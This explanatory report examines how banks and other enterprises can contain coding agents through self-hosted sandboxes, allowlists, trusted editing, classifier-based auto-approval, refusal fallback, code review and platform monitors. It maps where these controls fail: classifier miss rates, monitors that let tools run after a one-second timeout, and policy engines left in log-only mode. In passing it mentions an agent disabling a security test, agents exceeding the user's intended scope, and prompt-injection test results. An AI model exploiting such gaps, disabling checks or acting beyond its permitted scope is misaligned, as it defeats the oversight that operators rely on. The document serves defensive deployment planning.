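| Identifiers Anthropic receives | All, since it runs the sessions | All, since it runs the sessions | Session, agent and environment if requests go to Anthropic's own API; otherwise none |
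| Who enforces the network allowlist | Anthropic | Customer | Customer |

With a customer-run sandbox, Anthropic puts each job in a queue. A program on the bank's machine, called a worker, collects the job, runs each command the model requests and posts the result back. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* notes that the worker needs only outgoing connections, so the bank doesn't have to open its network to Anthropic. The bank can also shut down all its workers, which stops the agent from running any more commands in the sandbox, whatever the harness requests. Uncollected jobs stay in the queue, however, so somebody should cancel them before turning the workers on again.

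In the hosted service, Anthropic copies the code into the sandbox and sets up access so that the build-repair agent never handles the repository's token. Sessions with a customer-run sandbox can't use that feature, so the bank has to bring in the code itself. An engineer in a hurry might store a repository token in the sandbox, which would recreate the design that Anthropic abandoned. It would be better to use a sandbox provider that can add credentials to outgoing requests without the agent seeing them. Cloudflare has a proxy that can do this, and Anthropic describes a firewall at Vercel that does the same. Cloudflare's dashboard can also open a command line in a running sandbox, so the bank has to control who can log in to the dashboard.

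In the fully self-hosted version, the bank runs the server, its database and the workers, and Cornelißen reports that Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs. The agent's command line has all the rights of the worker that runs it. Only the container or virtual machine around the worker isolates the agent, and groups of users with different levels of trust need separate installations. For example, an agent that repairs the payments program shouldn't share an installation with one that updates the canteen menu. *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a report by The New Stack that customers have eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software.

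The text of the agent's work still goes to whoever runs the model. Vonk observes that the allowlist limits where an agent can go but not what reaches the model. If the agent opens a file that contains a password, the password is sent with the next model request.

If those requests go to Anthropic's own API, each includes identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment, which the bank can't turn off. The identifiers contain no names or content, but they encode when the bank's server created them. Anthropic can use them to attribute usage, so it could presumably tell that ten flagged requests came from the same overnight repair, even if it kept none of the text. They contain no information about the bank's firewall. If the bank sends its requests through Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic doesn't receive the identifiers. The choice of provider also affects which model answers, since on Anthropic's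 API another Claude model may answer by default when a safety filter declines a request.

Claude Code has a separate option called a self-hosted environment, now in public beta, and a customer could easily confuse the two. The harness runs on the customer's machine, but Anthropic still runs the queue and stores the transcript. Anthropic receives the conversation even when the customer sends its model requests to Bedrock or Google Cloud. A bank that chose Bedrock to keep its text away from Anthropic would therefore still be sending it there, although Anthropic would gain a record it could monitor. Anthropic does not offer these environments to organisations with zero data retention.

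If a machine in a Claude Code environment stops responding, Anthropic's server can reassign its session to another of the customer's machines, usually within minutes, so switching off one machine may not stop the agent. By default, each machine serves one owner and then exits, so that the customer's software can restart it with a clean disk. But an agent that takes requests in a Slack channel counts as a single owner, so with some settings, sessions that different people started can run on the same machine.

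### Do other companies supply the sandbox?

GitHub, a code-hosting company, puts strong limits on agents that run on its own machines and fewer on agents that run on its customers' machines. Its Copilot cloud agent works in a temporary environment where, according to GitHub, a firewall limits internet access by default. Since April, an organisation's administrators have been able to turn the firewall on or off for all their repositories and decide whether each repository's administrators may add addresses the agent can reach. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains that each repository's administrators make these choices unless the organisation's administrators do. So at a bank that never changed the default, the payments repository's administrators could switch off the firewall for the agent working on it.

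GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* explains that customers can also run this agent on their own build machines. They should not count on the built-in firewall there. A related GitHub agent, Copilot code review, has its own configurable firewall, but GitHub tells customers who run it on their own machines to set up network controls themselves, so that it doesn't have open access to their network or the internet. This suggests that the built-in firewall doesn't adequately restrict code review on those machines, and the coding agent probably has the same gap. A bank can check in a minute by having the build machine request a page from an address that isn't on the firewall's allowlist.

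This autumn, GitHub introduced a local sandbox for agents on a programmer's own computer. According to GitHub (2026), the sandbox is off by default in the Copilot app, but if it is on and the computer can't enforce the requested limits, the agent's command line stops with an error instead of running unprotected. A company can also require the sandbox and set policies that its programmers cannot weaken (GitHub, 2026). This is a good model for agents on customers' machines, because GitHub supplies the mechanism and the company can prevent the programmers whom the limits inconvenience from turning it off.

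GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents as automated jobs, start with read-only access and keep write access in separate jobs. But InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections don't cover customers' custom jobs or workflows with direct write permission, so a customer can undo the read-only default by adding one permission.

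Customers can run a sandbox for Anthropic's agents on services such as AWS Lambda MicroVMs and Google's GKE Agent Sandbox, and AWS and Google both publish guides for this. These services provide a well-isolated machine, but under Anthropic's division of duties, the customer still has to write the network rules. Local execution in OpenAI's toolkit likewise runs commands on machines that the customer has to secure.

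### What the bank has to get right

Anthropic's *Security model* lists the duties of a customer that runs its own sandbox. The table below applies them to the repair agent and adds settings for the internal network and the repository credential.

| Setting | What the bank should choose | What a mistake exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox image, the template for each new sandbox | Ordinary user account, read-only system files, only the programs that builds need | The agent's code can alter tools that later commands rely on |
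| Folders | The code under repair and a temporary folder | Other teams' code and stored passwords |
| Internet access | The git host and the package registry | Source code can go to any server in the world |
| Internal network | No route to live systems | A test can change real payments |
| Repository credential | Outside the sandbox, valid for one repository, able to propose changes but not release them | Any code that the credential opens |
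| Key to Anthropic's job queue, if Anthropic runs the harness | In a secrets store, replaced after any suspected leak | A thief can collect repair jobs and send back false results |
| Separation of jobs | A fresh sandbox for each repair | Leftovers from one repair can affect the next |
| Records | Network and process logs kept outside the sandbox | Nobody can reconstruct what a test program did |

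Internet access is the hardest of these to restrict. Anthropic used to treat an allowlist as a set of safe destinations, but now treats each entry as permission to do everything that the destination allows. A package registry may accept uploads as well as downloads, and a public git host holds other people's repositories as well as the bank's. The bank can reduce this access by keeping its own copy of the packages it uses on an internal server that lets the sandbox download but not upload.

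The list also needs maintenance. In February, GitHub's *Network configuration changes for Copilot coding agent* (2026) gave customers who ran the agent on their own machines two weeks' notice of a change to its connections. A missing address often causes a timeout that looks like a temporary network fault, and people can spend hours on it before they suspect the firewall. If one in fifty repairs needs an address that isn't on the bank's list, two repairs will be blocked each day. Adding a new address for each one and never removing any would grow the list from two entries to more than 700 in a year.

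Some settings protect less than their names suggest. Anthropic lets an agent keep notes between sessions in a memory store, which the customer can attach as read-only. Read-only access protects Anthropic's copy of the notes, but commands in the sandbox can still change the local copy, and later steps in the same session may use the altered version. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the commands the agent runs in a shell, but that the agent's file-editing tools and MCP servers run outside it. A programmer who sees that the sandbox is on may assume it covers the whole agent.

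The bank should most thoroughly test the parts it builds itself. Anthropic found that the standard isolation software in its products was dependable, while a network proxy it had written itself failed. A customer-run sandbox usually involves more custom parts, such as the scripts that fetch the code and clean up afterwards. On the Google Cloud version that Anthropic manages, customers also have to write their own worker.

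A tight sandbox can also keep out the bank's own security software. When Anthropic offered Cowork to large companies, their security teams asked why their detection tools couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. The isolation that contained the agent also blocked those tools. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this doesn't replace live monitoring. The bank has to arrange for process records from inside the sandbox before the agent starts work, or it will have only the network traffic visible at its firewall.

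### Stricter rules that nobody outside can see

A customer's network rules can be stricter than any a developer would set for everyone. Anthropic's hosted service has to suit many kinds of work, while the bank knows that this agent needs only two addresses. The bank can also take the decision away from the programmers, since at most banks a separate network team controls the firewall and a programmer has to ask that team to add an address. The firewall's rules hold even if code in the sandbox gains full control of its own machine. Only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work in that case, because they operate outside the virtual machine.

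Programmers can also benefit from a tight sandbox. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, with no network access by default, permission requests fell by 84% because the agent could work within the limits without asking.

However, nobody outside the bank can tell when the sandbox's rules change. Anthropic doesn't inspect the customer's sandbox image and couldn't detect tampering with it. Suppose the network team allows all outgoing traffic for an urgent release in March and forgets to restore the restrictions. The worker still returns test results, the model still answers, and the transcripts look much as they did before. If Anthropic ran the sandbox, it would at least know its own settings and could correct a bad default for every customer at once.

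*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds the same weakness across a wider range of controls. It rates twenty ways to govern AI models while they are in use and finds that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis, but only if the deployer cooperates. None of the twenty is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, with a second rater checking seven of them, but the point about cooperation hardly depends on the exact scores, because a deployer who runs a control such as a firewall can also turn it off.

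The bank's own sandbox is probably the better choice for protecting the bank, provided that the network team controls the rules. The bank would suffer from a leak of its source code, and it has the staff and the logs to investigate one. The case for the bank's sandbox is weaker when other people bear the harm. If the agent used the bank's internet connection to break into another company, that company would have depended on a firewall it could not check.

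A simple test would narrow the gap. Anthropic already documents an automated check that customers can run on a Claude Code machine image before deploying it. A bank could run a harmless program in the repair agent's sandbox every hour that tries to contact a forbidden address. If the connection succeeded, the security team would get an alert, and the bank could give its regulator the full results. This test would have detected the open firewall in March within an hour. It would not detect that a bank was running its agent in a different sandbox from the one it tested.

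## Do human approval and correction by a second model carry over?

A sandbox doesn't stop the agent's faulty rounding line, so a person or another system has to catch it before the bank uses the code. In trusted editing, a weaker model automatically repairs suspicious lines, but no enterprise platform appears to offer this as a finished feature. Companies instead rely on people to approve actions or review code, and increasingly on classifiers to approve actions in their place.

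### What trusted editing requires

A bank that runs the harness can put the editing model there, between the strong model and the tools. Claude Code lets customers attach hooks, small programs that the harness runs at set points, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* mentions that a hook can change an action's input. When the model tries to save the rounding line at 3:10 a.m., a hook could send the line and the code around it to a weaker model, then pass on the corrected version. But if a hook changes an action that Anthropic's server has already approved, Claude Code may block it. This is sensible because nobody has approved the new version, but the bank has to get the order of editing and approval right.

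If the bank hosts Managed Agents itself, it could also put the editor in a gateway, because Anthropic lets these customers send model requests through one. When Anthropic runs the harness, the bank can use only the worker in its sandbox, which could in principle alter a command before running it. Anthropic's session log would then show a different command from the one the sandbox ran, and an investigator would have to reconcile the two records.

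An editing model without enough knowledge of payments to recognise a rounding error may leave the faulty line unchanged or break a correct one. The bank also has to decide which model to trust, with far less evidence than the developer has.

Editing takes time and money too. If the editor took ten seconds per action (an invented figure), it would add 200 seconds to a twenty-action repair. An overnight repair can wait that long, so delay is probably not the main obstacle. The bank would also have to test the editor on its own code, and again whenever either model changed.

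*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system close to what these protocols need. CUGA is an open-source agent from IBM that customers can run on their own servers with an open-weight model. After the model writes code, CUGA checks it for sensitive tools and, if it finds any, waits for a person to approve the code before running it. A second model could correct the code at this point, but CUGA doesn't include that step. CUGA can also rewrite the agent's final answer, but only after the tools have run.

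With an open-weight model, CUGA's policies raised the completion rate on 26 office tasks from 49% to 82%, so intervening in the harness needn't make an agent less useful. But the benchmark measured task completion, not harm prevented, and the gains came largely from clearer instructions and from having the agent decline questions it couldn't answer.

The table compares the four nearest features in common use. The first three rows describe Anthropic's products.

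| Feature | Where it runs | Does it work through third-party clouds? | Can the customer turn it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Harness | Yes | Yes, by approving actions in advance or skipping the prompts |
| A classifier approves actions | Inference endpoint, or a separate model that the harness calls | Yes, by default in interactive sessions | Yes |
| Another model answers after a refusal | Inference endpoint on Anthropic's API and the Google Cloud version Anthropic manages; otherwise the customer's software | Yes, but usually the customer's software has to retry | Yes, though the refusals remain |
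| A colleague reviews code before it is merged | Code repository | Yes, whichever model wrote the code | Yes, by changing the repository's rules |

### A person approves each action

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness waits for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Because the harness enforces this step, it works the same whichever company serves the model.

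Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, while an earlier Anthropic count found 93%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so these rates alone don't show that people are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

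The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the result to promote an alternative. An engineer guarding the bank's payments program would probably do better than 13.6%. These limitations explain the decline over a session less easily, and that decline is consistent with how people use their settings. By June, 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

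People do scrutinise larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Anthropic also found that experienced users auto-approved actions about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often while it worked. These findings suggest that the bank's engineers could judge a complete repair better than twenty separate steps.

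None of this helps at 3:10 a.m., when nobody is there to approve actions. In current versions of Claude Code, unattended runs start in Manual mode unless the customer chooses otherwise, and the harness denies any action that needs approval. The bank can write rules that approve particular actions in advance, or a program that forwards approval requests to whoever is on call. The default is safe, but it would block most repairs on the first night, so an engineer who wanted the builds working by morning might approve every shell command in advance.

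### A classifier approves instead

Anthropic launched an alternative called auto mode in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). A second model reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor, including on Amazon Bedrock, Google's agent platform and Microsoft Foundry. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review.

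Auto mode allows most file reading and ordinary edits inside the project without review. Other actions generally go to the classifier, unless the customer has written a rule for them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same material more carefully. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision.

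When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and usually tries another way. This is the closest auto mode comes to correction, but the untrusted model writes the second attempt, rather than a more trusted model as in trusted editing.

Published tests of the classifier's accuracy differ widely in their results. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation, used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The last row below shows its headline figure, as reported in *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an article by the Chinese AI news outlet Machine Heart.

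| Actions tested | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff | Anthropic | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Anthropic | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Anthropic | Missed 5.7% |
| The 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | Anthropic | Missed 11% |
| Artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | Missed 12% at first, 7% after improvements |
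| 128 ambiguous permission scenarios | *Measuring the Permission Gate* | Missed 81% |

The 17% comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The 17% is still the most relevant of Anthropic's figures for our bank, because these were real mistakes by an agent trying to help. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

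The 81% may overstate the current risk, because the test was deliberately hard and Anthropic has changed the classifier since launch. But many of the harmful changes it missed were file edits, which the classifier doesn't review, and that gap applies directly to the repair agent. The rounding line is an ordinary edit inside the project, so auto mode would let the agent save it without review.

The classifier may be able to block the change later, when the agent submits it. Anthropic's default rules now block an agent from disabling a security test, as the bank's agent did on Monday in the earlier example. They also block changes that would send secrets out of the repository when the code runs, but neither rule covers a rounding error.

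Evidence from actual use favours auto mode over human approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

Trajectory Labs ran the one comparable outside test of OpenAI's Auto-review, using 72 scenarios in which web pages or files contained hostile instructions and trying each ten times. The attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, and in none against three Claude models in auto mode. These results reflect the models as well as the classifiers. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

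The customer's choices affect how well the classifier works. Anthropic lets each organisation list the repositories, storage and domains it trusts, so an over-generous list weakens the check. The reviewing model is Claude Sonnet 5 by default, but if the bank's policy excludes that model, the agent's model may end up reviewing its own actions, except that an Opus model takes over for an agent running on Fable. A bank that approved only one model, perhaps out of caution, could lose the independent reviewer.

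The bank's gateway can also interfere. If it drops the request for a server-side review, Claude Code sends the action to a classifier itself. If it garbles the verdict, Claude Code denies the action. Both responses are safe. The bank's administrators can also turn auto mode off for everyone, which returns programmers to Manual mode. This would be worse than leaving auto mode on if programmers then started skipping the prompts altogether, so administrators should first restrict the option to skip them.

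The bank has to turn auto mode on explicitly for the repair agent. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user. When Anthropic first described auto mode, an unattended run ended at that point. Now the agent keeps working without running the blocked action. The older behaviour seems better for an agent with access to payment software, since somebody ought to look at what it is doing after twenty blocked actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

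### Another model answers after a refusal

Several recent Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, such as one that could help with a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how a customer can have another Claude model answer instead. On Anthropic's own API and the Google Cloud version it manages, the server can switch models within a single request, using either Anthropic's recommended model or up to three that the customer names. Elsewhere, the customer's software has to resend the request. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes a credit that keeps Bedrock customers from paying twice to store the same conversation.

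Most customers have to request fallback, but self-hosted Managed Agents request it by default when they use Anthropic's API. Vonk reports that users get no notice when the model switches, and that the bank would notice only if it read back through the session. Setting `inference.model_fallback: false` turns fallback off.

Fallback resembles trusted editing in that a second, often less capable model takes over from the first. But a refusal depends on the subject of the conversation, not on whether the agent seems to be doing bad work. The cyber classifier might flag an agent that is repairing the bank's login code correctly, and it would miss the faulty rounding line.

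The second model also doesn't correct the first one's work. If the refusal comes before any output, there is nothing to correct, and the second model writes its own answer. If it comes partway through a streamed answer, the second model continues from the existing text without being asked to check it for faults. No third model checks the result in either case. Anthropic chooses the second model as suitable for the declined subject, which is different from having good reason to think it won't cause harm.

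After Anthropic's API switches models, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the replacement model for about an hour. A model the bank has never tested may therefore finish a repair that another model started. The API reports which model answered, so the bank can record this with each change and alert someone when it isn't the expected model.

Such switches may be common. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) cites Anthropic's June estimate that Fable 5 switches in under 5% of sessions, which would mean fewer than five of the bank's hundred daily repairs. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* warns that this later model refuses materially more often than previous Claude models. CloudThat, a consultancy, ran an assessment tool through Claude Code on Bedrock and found that every scan switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 shortly after starting. The warning looked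 like an availability fault, and the team had to investigate to find the cause.

Forrester points out that companies depend on these refusals but don't administer them. The bank can turn off the replacement model, but not the classifier that blocked the request. With the replacement model off, a refused repair stays unfinished until morning. That is probably better for the payments program, since a broken build does less damage than an untested repair.

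### A colleague reviews the code

Code review takes place in the repository, so it works the same way no matter who runs the model, the harness or the sandbox, provided that the bank still requires it. According to Anthropic, engineers at Adobe and at Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, let agents work in auto mode and then review the finished changes. Nuro's agents work overnight and have their changes ready by morning, which would also suit our bank, whose release system deploys repairs after the programmers arrive.

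A reviewer who knows the payments program has a fair chance of spotting the rounding error. The reviewer can also correct it, so review is the only one of the four features that does what trusted editing is meant to do. But review covers only the code, so it can't prevent the agent from deleting a database while testing a repair, which happens before anyone opens the change.

The bank should enforce review through the repository's own rules, using a setting called branch protection to reject changes to the main version of the code that a colleague hasn't approved. The agent's credential must also lack permission to change these rules. Auto mode offers only partial protection. By default, its classifier stops the agent from approving its own change or merging one that no human has approved. But it now lets the agent send changes directly to the main version, which Anthropic listed as a blocked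 action when it first described auto mode.

An instruction is weaker still. If a programmer tells the agent to wait for a review before deploying, the classifier treats this as a reason to block deployment, but the instruction may disappear when the harness condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything the customer needs to guarantee.

### What reviewing costs

Suppose the repair agent takes 2,000 actions a day, the classifier flags 2% of them, and a person spends five minutes reviewing each flagged action. These invented figures give 40 reviews a day, or 3 hours and 20 minutes of work, which one person could fit around other duties. A bank with fifty such agents would need about 21 full-time reviewers.

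The flag rate matters a lot. The table keeps the five minutes and an eight-hour shift, and adds two rates at which Anthropic's classifier blocked harmless actions: 0.4% for the whole system and 8.5% for its quick first stage alone.

| Share of actions a person reviews | Reviews a day, one agent | Time a day, one agent | Full-time reviewers, fifty agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 8 | 40 minutes | 4 |
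| 2% | 40 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 21 |
| 8.5% | 170 | 14 hours 10 minutes | 89 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 166 hours 40 minutes | 1,042 |

The 21 reviewers are a minimum, because the agents also work at weekends. If each reviewer works five days a week, the bank would need about 29, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Even with one agent, if the 40 flags fell at random, about a third of repairs would contain at least one flagged action, and many of those repairs would have to wait until morning.

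Reviewers would also get tired. Someone who handles one flag every five minutes reaches the fiftieth after a little over four hours, and at that point the people in Anthropic's experiment were catching about one dangerous command in twenty. Flagged actions should include more real problems than ordinary permission requests do, which may keep reviewers more alert. The bank could check whether it does by adding a few harmless test cases to the queue.

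Reviewing whole repairs takes more time in total but is easier to divide among staff. At ten minutes each, the agent's hundred repairs take 16 hours and 40 minutes a day. If the bank has 400 programmers, each reads one repair every four days. With fifty agents, each programmer would have to read twelve or thirteen a day, which would take over two hours. The bank would probably have to reserve full review for programs that can move money and rely on the classifier for the rest.

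## How are enterprise agents actually configured?

Code review and a sandbox protect the bank only if somebody sets them up. Many customers probably keep most of their agent platform's default settings, so the defaults matter. Microsoft's and Amazon's platforms record some activity by default, but they leave most limits on an agent's actions for the customer to add. It is harder to find out whether customers add them. Much of the evidence comes from surveys, and companies that sell security or monitoring products paid for some of the best-known ones.

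### What the platforms switch on

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building business agents, often with little programming. Agent 365, which Microsoft (2026) put on general sale in May, keeps a register of a company's agents and collects records of what they do. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents, with separate components for memory, tools and a gateway. In the table below, "optional" means the customer has to set the feature up. Features marked "not checked" may still exist.

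| Platform | Logging | Tool restrictions | Approval steps | Stop function | Agents built elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | On, but customers can turn off the audit log | Optional | Optional for each tool, scheduled for September 2026 | Administrators can quarantine an agent | Through Agent 365 |
| Agent 365 | On with a licence, for agents built on Microsoft's main platforms | Optional | For publishing an agent; for single actions, not checked | Administrators can block an agent | Yes, but activity records only if the agent's developer connects it |
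| AgentCore | On for the agent itself, optional for other components | Optional | Not checked | Not checked | Logging only with extra setup; the rest not checked |
| Salesforce Agentforce, ServiceNow, Google's agent platform | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Copilot Studio records who created, changed or published an agent. Customers can't stop this collection, but they can turn off the audit logs in Purview, Microsoft's compliance portal, and set the retention period for conversation text to zero days. Some channels are also exempt from logging. An audit log entry contains the time, the user and a reference number for the transcript, which is stored elsewhere. With zero-day retention, an investigator could learn from the log that an employee used an agent at 3:10 a.m., but not what either of them wrote.

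With an Agent 365 licence, agents built on Copilot Studio and Microsoft's other main platforms send their activity records automatically. Microsoft stores no records from before the licence began and deletes later ones after 30 days. A bank that discovered in December that an agent had loosened a permission in October would need its own copy of the October records.

On AgentCore, the amount of detail recorded depends on the component. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data* lists only metrics, such as the number of calls, as the default record for a gateway. If the repair agent's tool calls pass through one, the bank could see that it handled 2,000 calls in a day, but not which files the agent opened. To get the gateway's logs, the bank has to choose a place to store them. The built-in tools, which include a code interpreter and a browser, supply no logs by default,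 according to AWS's *Add observability to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resources*, but the bank can write its own. Until it does, there may be no record of what a test program did while it ran, because the provider's transcript lacks that information too.

Traces, which connect the steps of a single run, need a one-time setup for each AWS account. AWS's *Get started with AgentCore Observability* suggests that its command-line deployment tool does this setup automatically. Two teams at the same bank could therefore have different records because they deployed their agents differently.

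### Restrictions that customers have to write

A connector in Copilot Studio links an agent to another service, such as a mailbox or a database. By default, every employee who builds agents can use every connector, according to Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities*. Administrators can write data policies that block a connector or put it in a separate group from others. For example, a bank could put the connectors for its customer database and for outside websites in different groups, so that no agent can pass data from one to the other.

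Microsoft has enforced these policies for all customers since early 2025 and no longer grants exemptions. An agent that breaks a policy can't be published, so the bank doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing the problem. However, a company that has written no policies gets no protection from this enforcement.

AgentCore's Policy feature, by contrast, denies every action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that allows it, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. But the customer must first create a policy engine, attach it to a gateway, and choose whether it enforces its decisions. In log-only mode, the engine records which calls it would have denied but lets them through, according to AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*.

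AWS offers a log-only mode for testing, which is sensible because an untested rule could block half the night's repairs. But a team could finish testing and never turn enforcement on. The bank could then truthfully tell an auditor that its gateway has a policy engine, even though the engine blocks nothing.

Copilot Studio also lets agents use their makers' credentials by default, though administrators have been able to block this since late August, according to a notice reproduced by the IT company itelio. If a payroll manager builds an agent with her own credentials and shares it with her department, her colleagues may get answers from files that their own accounts can't open. New agents require sign-in, but makers can remove that requirement and let anyone with the link use the agent, unless an administrator has blocked the option. Microsoft warns makers before publication if they have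 changed the security defaults.

### A monitor with one second to answer

Copilot Studio has built-in protection against hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Customers can also connect an outside monitor, which may be their own software, Microsoft Defender or another company's product, though this option is still in preview. Before each tool call, the agent sends the monitor the recent conversation, the results of earlier tools, the proposed call and the agent's reason for it. The monitor replies with "allow" or "block".

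This is close to what control researchers want, and the agent's builder doesn't have to run the monitor. But if the monitor doesn't answer within one second, Microsoft lets the tool run. If the bank's repair agent used this feature and the monitor went down for ten minutes, the agent would take about fourteen actions, most of a repair, without the monitor checking any of them.

Letting the tool run when a monitor fails keeps agents working. That is probably the right choice for an agent that answers questions about holiday allowances, but it is the wrong one for an agent that changes payment software. Administrators can choose to block the tool instead when the monitor returns an error or answers late, but elsewhere on the same page Microsoft describes the one-second rule without mentioning this exception. A bank could check whether the block setting covers late answers by making a test monitor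 wait two seconds before it answers.

The time limit also restricts which monitors a customer can use. A program that checks commands against a forbidden list can answer in a few milliseconds. A model that reasons through the evidence, as the second stage of Anthropic's classifier does, may well exceed the limit, and a person certainly would.

### Approval and stopping

Microsoft scheduled a separate approval step in Copilot Studio for September. *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a switch for each tool that pauses the agent until a person approves or denies the call. The pause doesn't depend on the agent's instructions, so the agent can't skip it by misreading them. However, the maker decides which tools need approval and is often the person who most wants the agent to work without interruptions.

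Copilot Studio agents that operate software through the screen have a weaker form of review. The agent can email a reviewer when it needs confirmation, but when it does so depends on the model's own behaviour. Microsoft warns customers not to rely on these requests as a fail-safe. A company that used either feature could fairly report in a survey that it had human review.

An administrator can stop an agent by quarantining it through an API, which leaves it visible but unusable. This requires one of three senior roles, which the person on night duty may not have. Quarantine also doesn't work on classic chatbots, an older type of Copilot Studio agent. Microsoft notes that the API returns its normal success code for these chatbots even though they stay available, so an administrator could wrongly believe they had stopped. The Microsoft 365 admin center has a separate block button, which Microsoft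 describes as affecting an agent's availability. Before relying on either method, a customer would need to test whether it interrupts a task already under way.

### Evidence from records and public documents

Anthropic's figures on permission prompts in Claude Code come from usage records, so they reflect what people did, which can differ from what people remember or would like to report. But the figures cover one coding product, whose users may not resemble the people who build agents in Copilot Studio.

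Published accounts of deployments are a less direct source. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) used public information to score 35 deployments on a five-level maturity scale, which covers control of single agents, interactions among agents, human supervision and large-scale operations. All 35 fell in the lowest band.

That result is less damning than it looks, partly because the index gives most of the weight to a deployment's weakest area. Telukunta and colleagues also found that none of the 22 tools they examined fully covered interactions among agents, so a company with excellent logs and careful approvals could still score near the bottom for lacking that coverage. Companies also have good reasons not to publish their security settings, and a scorer who works from public documents can't credit undisclosed controls.

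The platform companies could supply much better evidence. AWS could presumably count how many gateways have a policy engine that enforces its decisions, and Microsoft could count how many customers have connected an outside monitor and set it to block when it fails. These totals would not identify any customer. They would also show how often firms buy a control but leave it in test mode, which a survey can hardly reveal because the person answering may not know.

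### What the surveys asked

Many of the figures in circulation come from three surveys published between August and October. VentureBeat surveyed its readers and panel members. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, surveyed technology leaders for Cequence Security. The third survey, *Splunk State of Observability*, is from Splunk, a monitoring company owned by Cisco.

| Survey | Who paid | Who answered | What it asked | Main result |
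|---|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, August wave | VentureBeat's own research; outside funding not checked | 140 readers and panel members | Does the firm let some changes reach live systems on automated evaluation alone, or is it building towards this within a year? | 56% of firms with autonomous agents, down from 75% in July |
| EMA | Cequence, which sells agent security | 202 IT and security decision-makers at firms with at least 1,000 employees | Has an agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access? | 65% said yes |
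| Splunk | Cisco, which sells monitoring | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff in ten countries | Has the organisation clearly defined who owns the monitoring of AI? | 38% said no |

Survey sponsors commonly influence results without falsifying anything, by choosing questions whose answers make their product look necessary. Rubrik, which sells software for monitoring agents and undoing their mistakes, supported an Economist Enterprise survey of 804 business leaders, according to AAP. Some of the findings may still be right, but any figure that supports Rubrik's sales pitch needs closer checking.

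### Did firms lose trust in automated checks?

VentureBeat's headline describes the 56% as firms trusting agents to make production changes, meaning changes to live systems. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 32% of firms with autonomous agents already allowed such changes without human review, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were building towards it. About 38 of all 140 respondents worked at firms that already allowed them. Over the same month, the share of agent-using firms that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

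Chance alone probably doesn't explain the 19-point fall. The July wave had 108 respondents, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut*. If about 90 of them worked at firms with autonomous agents, and if both waves had been random samples, the true fall would lie between 6 and 32 points.

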